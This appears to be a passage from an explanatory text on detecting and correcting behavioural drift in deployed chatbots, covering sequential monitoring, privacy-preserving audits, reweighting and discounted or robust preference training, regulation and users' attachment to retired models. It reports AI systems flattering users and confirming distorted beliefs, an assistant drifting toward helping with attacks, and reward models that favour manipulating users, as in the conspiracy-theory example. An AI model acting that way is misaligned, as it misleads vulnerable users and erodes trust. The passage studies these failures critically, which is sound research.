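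Sequential tests are a better solution because they accumulate evidence from one week to the next. Li's monitor for graders, described earlier, uses a running product, which also works for failures. To test whether a failure rate has risen from 1% to 2%, the team starts the product at 1. Each conversation with a failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.01, or 2, and each conversation without one multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. After 100 conversations, the product is about 0.73 if one of them contained a failure and about 3 if three did.

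As with graders, raising the alarm when the product reaches 20 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. If the rate is 2% from the start, this takes about 850 conversations on average.

This version is slow to detect a problem that begins later. After 5,000 conversations at the normal rate, the product will typically have shrunk to less than a millionth, and it could take nearly 5,000 more at the higher rate to reach 20. The usual remedy is to reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which is called a cumulative sum test. The 5% guarantee then no longer holds, and the test will eventually raise a false alarm. The team can make false alarms rarer by raising the limit above 20, but this also slows detection.

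A running product can also continue across versions, which helps a company that updates its model every few hours and can't read 800 conversations for each version. An alarm would then show that failures had recently become more common, but the team would still have to work out which update was responsible, or whether the users had changed.

### Auditing private conversations at scale

Having people read thousands of private conversations is slow and intrusive. Anthropic's Clio system uses language models to read them and gives researchers only aggregated results. Sharma and colleagues used it to look for disempowerment potential in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out mostly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe and summarised the relevant behaviour.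 Software then grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group without quoting anyone.

More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of the human label, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The screening step also dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The results are therefore better for comparing topics than for establishing exact rates.

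The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting someone's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, so an audit of 800 random conversations would often find no examples. But the risks were concentrated in certain topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic. An audit of 300 relationship and lifestyle conversations would therefore find about 24 such cases. Growth in personal use would also raise the overall rate, even if the model's behavior didn't change.

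In most of the groups of conversations involving the risk of distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Often, a user asked Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did so, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user built on the answer. Tests that examine only one answer could miss how serious the conversation had become.

Sharma and colleagues measured the rise over time in rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps those longer than ordinary ones. They applied the same classifiers throughout. The rise was steepest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took place over several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it.

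The change in topics does not explain the trend either. Signs that users were vulnerable also became more common. More vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, or existing users may have become more comfortable talking about their problems. The researchers could not separate these explanations from the effects of the new models and did not attribute the trend to any one cause. A company can avoid depending on ratings by running the classifiers on a random sample of conversations every month and keeping the rates after it deletes the conversations.

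User ratings can't serve as the audit. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with disempowerment potential above average, and that this was consistent across topics. An A/B test based on thumbs ratings could therefore favour a version that produced more of these conversations.

### Separating changes in users from changes in the model

When failures become more common, a team can use replay to look for the cause. It runs both the old and the new model on both old and new requests. These invented figures show how often each combination fails:

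| | Last year's requests | This year's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| This year's model | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The real failure rate rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. Changing only the requests would have added 0.6 percentage points, and changing only the model would have added 0.2. The remaining 0.6 points appear only when both change, so a test on last year's requests would have missed them.

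For this comparison, the developer has to keep the old model and have permission to store some old requests, and should use the same graders throughout. The table doesn't show why the requests changed. If an earlier update attracted the new users, the model indirectly caused the shift, and only a comparison with a held-back group could help show that.

### When test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety tests depend on the model staying the same between testing and use. If a model kept learning from its users, evaluators would have tested a version that no longer existed. The essay imagines a coding assistant that refuses to help with attacks on computer systems. Some users object, many of them truthfully, that they are security professionals. Because the assistant learns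 from what satisfies people, it gradually gives in more readily to anyone who objects. The original test of its refusals is then out of date, although nobody attacked the assistant or meant to change them.

This scenario is hypothetical, and according to the essay, continual learning at scale has not yet arrived for the most advanced models. Cursor's Composer is an intermediate case. The company tests each version before releasing it, but it could replace the model more than a hundred times before a month-long outside evaluation was finished.

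The essay proposes setting a limit on how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and requiring new tests if the model exceeds it. The limit has to apply to the total change since the last full evaluation. In the earlier example of selection between two candidates, the share of agreeable answers rose from 10% to almost 49% over 22 rounds, but never by more than 2.5 percentage points in one round. A test that compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a rise of three points would have passed every version.

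The essay treats tests of a frozen model as valid until the next update. The model's answer to a given request does stay the same, apart from random variation, but its average failure rate can change because it also depends on what people ask. A developer should therefore store the mix of requests with each test result and repeat the test when the mix has changed by more than a set amount.

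## Correcting drift and changing the criterion

Once tests show that a model has drifted, the developer has to find the cause before choosing a remedy, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A bad update | The previous model does better on the same recent requests | Roll back |
| An unrepresentative sample | Some users' share of the training data is far from their share of traffic | Reweight the data |
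| An outdated reward model | Agreement with reviewers falls on fresh cases | Collect new judgments and retrain it |
| One criterion for conflicting uses | Errors on one kind of request lean the same way | Give each use its own criterion |
| An incomplete intention | Criterion and reviewers follow the guidelines, but the designers reject the result | Rewrite the guidelines and the criterion |

A rollback is the fastest remedy, and OpenAI restored the earlier GPT‑4o in about a day. But it brings back only the old model. In the last section's invented example, going back to last year's model would cut failures from 2.4% to 1.6%, not to the original 1.0%, because users would still be sending this year's requests. The criterion that produced the bad update also stays in place, so the next round of training may produce a similar model. The logs still contain conversations with the withdrawn version.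 If its flattery earned many thumbs-up, the developer should leave those conversations out of the next training set or have reviewers judge them again.

New judgments help when the people giving them can recognise a good answer but the reward model hasn't been trained on enough recent cases, which may be what happened at Meta. If the judgments themselves are the problem, collecting more won't help. For example, another million ratings from people who like flattery would train the reward model to predict that preference more accurately.

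In the earlier chatbot example, the developer could keep users' ratings as the criterion for work tasks and use careful reviewers' verdicts for advice. Splitting the ratings by type of request but still using them for both would be worse for people who want advice, because the model would be agreeable with all of them, however few they were. The developer would also need software to sort the requests, and some requests belong in both groups, such as "Is my business plan good enough to quit my job for?"

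An incomplete intention is the hardest cause to recognise, because every measurement may look fine. Suppose the guidelines ask for accurate and supportive answers but don't mention long conversations. If a user keeps asking whether his neighbours are spying on him, each reply could satisfy the guidelines while the conversation as a whole makes him more afraid. More data won't fix this, so the designers have to decide how the model should respond in such conversations and update the anchor set to match.

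### Reweighting

Reweighting makes some examples count more in training and others less. Each group's weight is its share of the target mix divided by its share of the sample. If half the ratings in the chatbot example concern advice and the developer wants to restore the old mix of 90% work and 10% advice, the weights are

0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for work and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for advice.

Candour then wins again, by the same margin as under the old mix.

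The price is a noisier estimate. A standard measure of how many equally weighted examples a weighted sample is worth is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 examples, half of each kind, that is

1,000² / (500 × 1.8² + 500 × 0.2²) = 1,000,000 / 1,640, or about 610.

Increasing the weight of a tiny group reduces the effective sample size much more. If newcomers supply 1% of the examples but 20% of the traffic, each of their examples needs a weight of 20, and the 1,000 examples are only about as informative as 215 equally weighted ones. The ten newcomer examples carry a fifth of the total weight, so a few odd or malicious ratings could change the result. Collecting more examples from newcomers would be safer.

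Reweighting ratings to match the old mix of users doesn't correct the criterion for advice. Advice-seekers still prefer agreeable answers, and the weights only keep their ratings from deciding the outcome. A model that could tell requests for advice from other requests would still learn to flatter advice-seekers.

Restoring the old mix also differs from correcting a biased sample. If advice makes up a fifth of requests but a third of ratings, because advice-seekers rate twice as often, weights of 1.2 for work and 0.6 for advice make the ratings match the actual traffic. This correction loses little information, since 1,000 weighted ratings are as informative as about 926 unweighted ones. But if advice really has grown to half of all requests, returning to 90/10 means training for a population that no longer exists. Returning to 90/10 gives the right answer in this example only because the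 designers want candour on both kinds of request. If agreeable answers had been right for advice, it would have made the model worse for half its users.

### Discounting old judgments

When people's idea of a good answer has changed, the developer may want to give recent judgments more weight than old ones. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adds this weighting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

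DPO uses the formula for ideal reward training from the section on repeated selection, where the probability of answer x is proportional to p₀(x)e^(r(x)/β). Turned round, the formula gives the score that the trained model implies:

r(x) = β × ln(p(x) / p₀(x)) + a constant.

An answer has a high implied score if training has made it much more likely than it was at the start. For each pair, DPO adjusts the weights to raise the implied score of the answer people preferred relative to that of the answer they rejected.

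Son and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by γ^(T − t − 1), where t is the time of the judgment, T is the present and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.95, the newest judgments have a weight of 1, those 14 steps older count about half as much, and those 50 steps older about 8% as much. Discounting therefore reduces the effective amount of data, as reweighting does. By the measure above, 10,000 pairs spread evenly over 100 steps would count as only about 3,850.

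The researchers tested the method on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, using simulated changes in preference. In one test, the preferred answers to questions about world affairs moved gradually from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. The discounted method picked the currently preferred answer more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other tests, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's choices to another's. The gap reached 20% when the switch came late and affected most of the pairs, because ordinary DPO mainly learned the old preferences. When preferences didn't change, the two methods did equally well. Giving the model the date of each judgment made little difference.

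These results may overstate how well the method works. In one set of tests, Son and colleagues chose γ with a formula that includes the date of the switch, which a real developer wouldn't know. They also tested only on preferences from the latest period. If users ask about tax every spring, the model might have largely forgotten last year's judgments by the time they are needed again.

Discounting can also speed up criterion drift when the users have changed but the right answers haven't. Suppose advice makes up 10% of the ratings for 50 steps and 50% for the next 50. With equal weights, advice averages 30%, just below the switching point of one third, so candour wins. With γ = 0.95, the later half carries 93% of the weight, advice rises to 47%, and agreeableness wins. Discounting favours recent ratings whether or not the standard has changed, so before using it a team should have reviewers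 judge some old requests again to check that it has.

### Training for more than one population

A developer could instead prepare for a change of users before it happens. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, train a model to do as well as possible on the worst dataset within a set distance of the real one. They developed two versions. The simpler one gives each pair a weight proportional to

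e^((loss − average loss)/τ).

Pairs that the model currently gets wrong therefore count more, and a smaller τ makes the difference larger. With τ = 0.1, a pair whose loss is 0.1 above average counts about 2.7 (e) times as much as one with average loss. The other version adds a penalty if small changes to the examples would greatly change the loss.

In the clearest test of a shift, the researchers trained the small model GPT‑2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually changed the test to reward anger. Ordinary DPO did best while the test resembled the training data, so the two robust versions do worse if users never change. As the test moved away from the training data, ordinary DPO got much worse, while both robust versions stayed fairly steady.

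Other results are harder to interpret because they come from benchmarks of general ability, which are weak evidence of how the model would serve a different group of users. With a Llama model of 8 billion weights and τ = 0.01, the simpler version raised the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 0.62 to 0.75 and on a mathematics benchmark from 0.03 to 0.22, but its multistep reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.36. In all these experiments, software rather than people supplied the preferences.

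The theoretical upper bound on error shrinks more slowly with added data for discounted and robust training than for ordinary training. It is proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs, rather than n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. These are only upper bounds, derived for simplified models, so real training may do better.

If the developer knows which group each example comes from, it can protect the worst-off group directly. Xu and colleagues describe a method by Ramesh and colleagues that calculates the DPO loss for each group and concentrates on the groups doing worst. In another method, by Chakraborty and colleagues, the developer trains several reward models for different subpopulations, then trains the language model to raise the lowest of their scores.

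In the chatbot example, such a rule would have no switching point. If the model must use one style, candour gives its less satisfied group 65% approval and agreeableness gives its less satisfied group 60%, so the rule chooses candour whatever the mix of requests. When half of requests are for advice, this choice lowers overall approval from 72.5% to 67.5%. The rule favours candour here only because of these figures, and protecting the least satisfied users does not always protect users from flattery. If advice-seekers approved of candid answers 55% of the time, the rule would choose agreeableness at every mix, including one with hardly any advice.

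Robust training also can't make up for people missing from the data. The simpler version only reweights existing pairs, so if nobody in the data writes in Kazakh, no weighting will add a Kazakh speaker's judgment. Like Hashimoto and colleagues' method, it also gives extra weight to mistaken labels.

### Whose preferences should count

All these methods need someone to decide whose judgments the model should satisfy. A frozen criterion goes out of date, but one that follows users can reward a model for changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this problem with a mathematical model in which a user's scores depend on their state of mind, m, and the AI's actions can alter m. If R_m is the score that a user in state m gives a step, two possible totals over a conversation are:

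- following the user: R_m₀(step 0) + R_m₁(step 1) + R_m₂(step 2) + …
- keeping the first standard: R_m₀(step 0) + R_m₀(step 1) + R_m₀(step 2) + …

In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one +100. If the total uses the score Bob gives at each step, it is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises this total over three or more steps will therefore convert him, although he didn't want it to.

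Keeping Bob's first standard prevents this if he starts out as a sceptic. If he already believes conspiracy theories when the developer measures his preferences, the system will keep showing them to him under the same rule. If he later begins to doubt them, the system would push him back towards them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and warn that periodically retraining the reward model may not end it, because a believer will ask for more of the same every time.

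A fixed standard can even push people away from the preferences it came from. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet, and his AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet, he hates it. A system that maximises the original Derek's score would keep encouraging him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a serious fault in each:

| Whose judgment counts | Main fault |
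|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making users easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | Ignores any objection they had before the system influenced them |
| The user's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| The one they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that, and can still reward influence |
| The user's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave doing nothing as the only option |
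| The user's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Can reward clickbait, which pays off at once |
| One that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to make and defend that choice |
| Every one the user might have, none of which may rate the AI as worse than no AI | May also leave doing nothing as the only option |

These examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't estimate how often it will. They have one user, a handful of possible actions and preferences that the designers know exactly. They also assume that training finds the best plan over several steps. A loop that scores each answer separately is less likely to favor a loss now for a gain later, and Bob's conversion brings a gain only from the third step. But the clickbait case needs no planning, and a developer that chooses between versions by how much people use them over a week rewards effects that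 take days to appear. The simulation by Williams, Carroll and colleagues later showed that training on simulated users' feedback could teach a model to manipulate some of them.

In response to this work, Son and colleagues explicitly treat present preferences as the most important, train on those, and then release a model that doesn't change. This is reasonable when outside events have changed people's preferences. But if an earlier version of the model changed them, discounting old judgments would throw away the evidence of what people wanted before.

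A developer can get some of that evidence from users it has kept on an old version. Suppose approval of agreeable advice rises from 85% to 92% among people who received every update, but only to 86% in a randomly chosen group that did not. The updates probably caused six points of the seven-point rise, and the developer shouldn't treat those six as a reason to reward agreeableness more. Discounting them is close to the fourth rule in the table and has the same weakness. If an update taught people to recognise bad advice, the held-back group would not have learned it, and the comparison alone couldn't show that the new preferences were better.

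The choice of rule therefore can't be left to the loop. One workable approach is to let changes in ratings trigger a review, but allow only named people to change the criterion, after they have read the disputed cases and recorded their reasons. Designers can be wrong or self-interested, and Carroll and colleagues point out that commercial incentives often conflict with users' welfare. But others can at least challenge a recorded decision, whereas a criterion that follows ratings automatically can reverse without anyone deciding to change it.

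### Rules for planned updates

Regulators face a related problem. A safety approval means little if the developer can then change the product freely, but requiring a new approval for every update would make frequent updates impractical. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI get some changes approved in advance. The FDA issued the final version of its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in August 2025.

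A predetermined change control plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. Other changes may still need a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

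The European Union's AI Act has similar provisions for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Under Article 43, changes to such a system don't require a new assessment if the developer determined them in advance and documented them for the initial assessment.

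These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery.

Neither set of rules covers most updates to a general chatbot, but both offer a useful template. A developer could write down how often it will retrain, which data it will use, which tests each version must pass, and how much the model and the mix of requests may change before the plan no longer applies. Such a plan suits routine retraining against a known criterion. It works less well when designers rewrite the criterion because users have started doing something nobody foresaw, so that kind of change should probably trigger a full review.

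### Users who miss the old model

Even a justified correction can hurt people who were attached to the model as it was. The best evidence comes from a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, described in Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and the AI companion app Replika, covering the 30 days before and after a major change to each.

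In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. The share of negative posts then rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users of both said their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

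A language model classified the posts, and two of the researchers checked 350 by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). Negative posts about Replika were unusually common on 29 of the 30 days after the change. The team also ran seven surveys with 1,452 people. In the main survey, active Replika users expected to grieve more over their companion than over any of the inanimate things in the comparison, including a car and a favourite app.

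People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and distressed wording in a post isn't enough to diagnose its writer. The figures are shares of posts, so they don't measure what share of users was upset. Only the GPT‑5 case resembles a correction for sycophancy, and that release changed the whole model at once, so some of the anger may have been about other changes.

How a company makes the change seems to matter. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a separate analysis of 1,482 posts from a campaign to bring back GPT‑4o. About 27% showed emotional attachment, but the study identified the forced switch as the main reason for the collective protest. OpenAI later made GPT‑4o available again. Landes reports in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots* that Replika also gave some earlier users limited access to older models.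 *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions in which a lack of support during the transition was associated with several worse immediate reactions. This correlation doesn't prove that support would have prevented those reactions.

De Freitas recommends that companies minimise updates that change a model's warmth or personality. Taken strictly, this would prevent a developer from correcting a model whose warmth had turned into flattery. The recommendation better supports catching such faults early, before many people have built habits around them, and giving notice when a correction is urgent. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, report that no platform has yet deliberately designed a way to end users' relationships with chatbots.

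Offering the old model for a while gives people time to adjust, but it also exposes them to the fault for longer. If the fault is dangerous, such as encouraging delusions, the developer may have to withdraw the model at once and offer help instead. The people who choose to stay on the old version also can't serve as a held-back group for measuring the update's effects, because they are the ones who liked the old version most.

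Users' reactions can undo the correction if they enter the next round of training. In the chatbot example, making the model candid again would lower overall approval by five points. Under a criterion based on ratings, that fall would count as a fault, and training would push the model back towards agreeableness. The developer therefore needs to change the criterion before or together with the model, and to decide before the release how large a fall in approval it will accept. Complaints are still worth reading because some will point to real mistakes in the new version. Reviewers can separate those from complaints that the model no longer agrees with everything, and use only the first kind in training.
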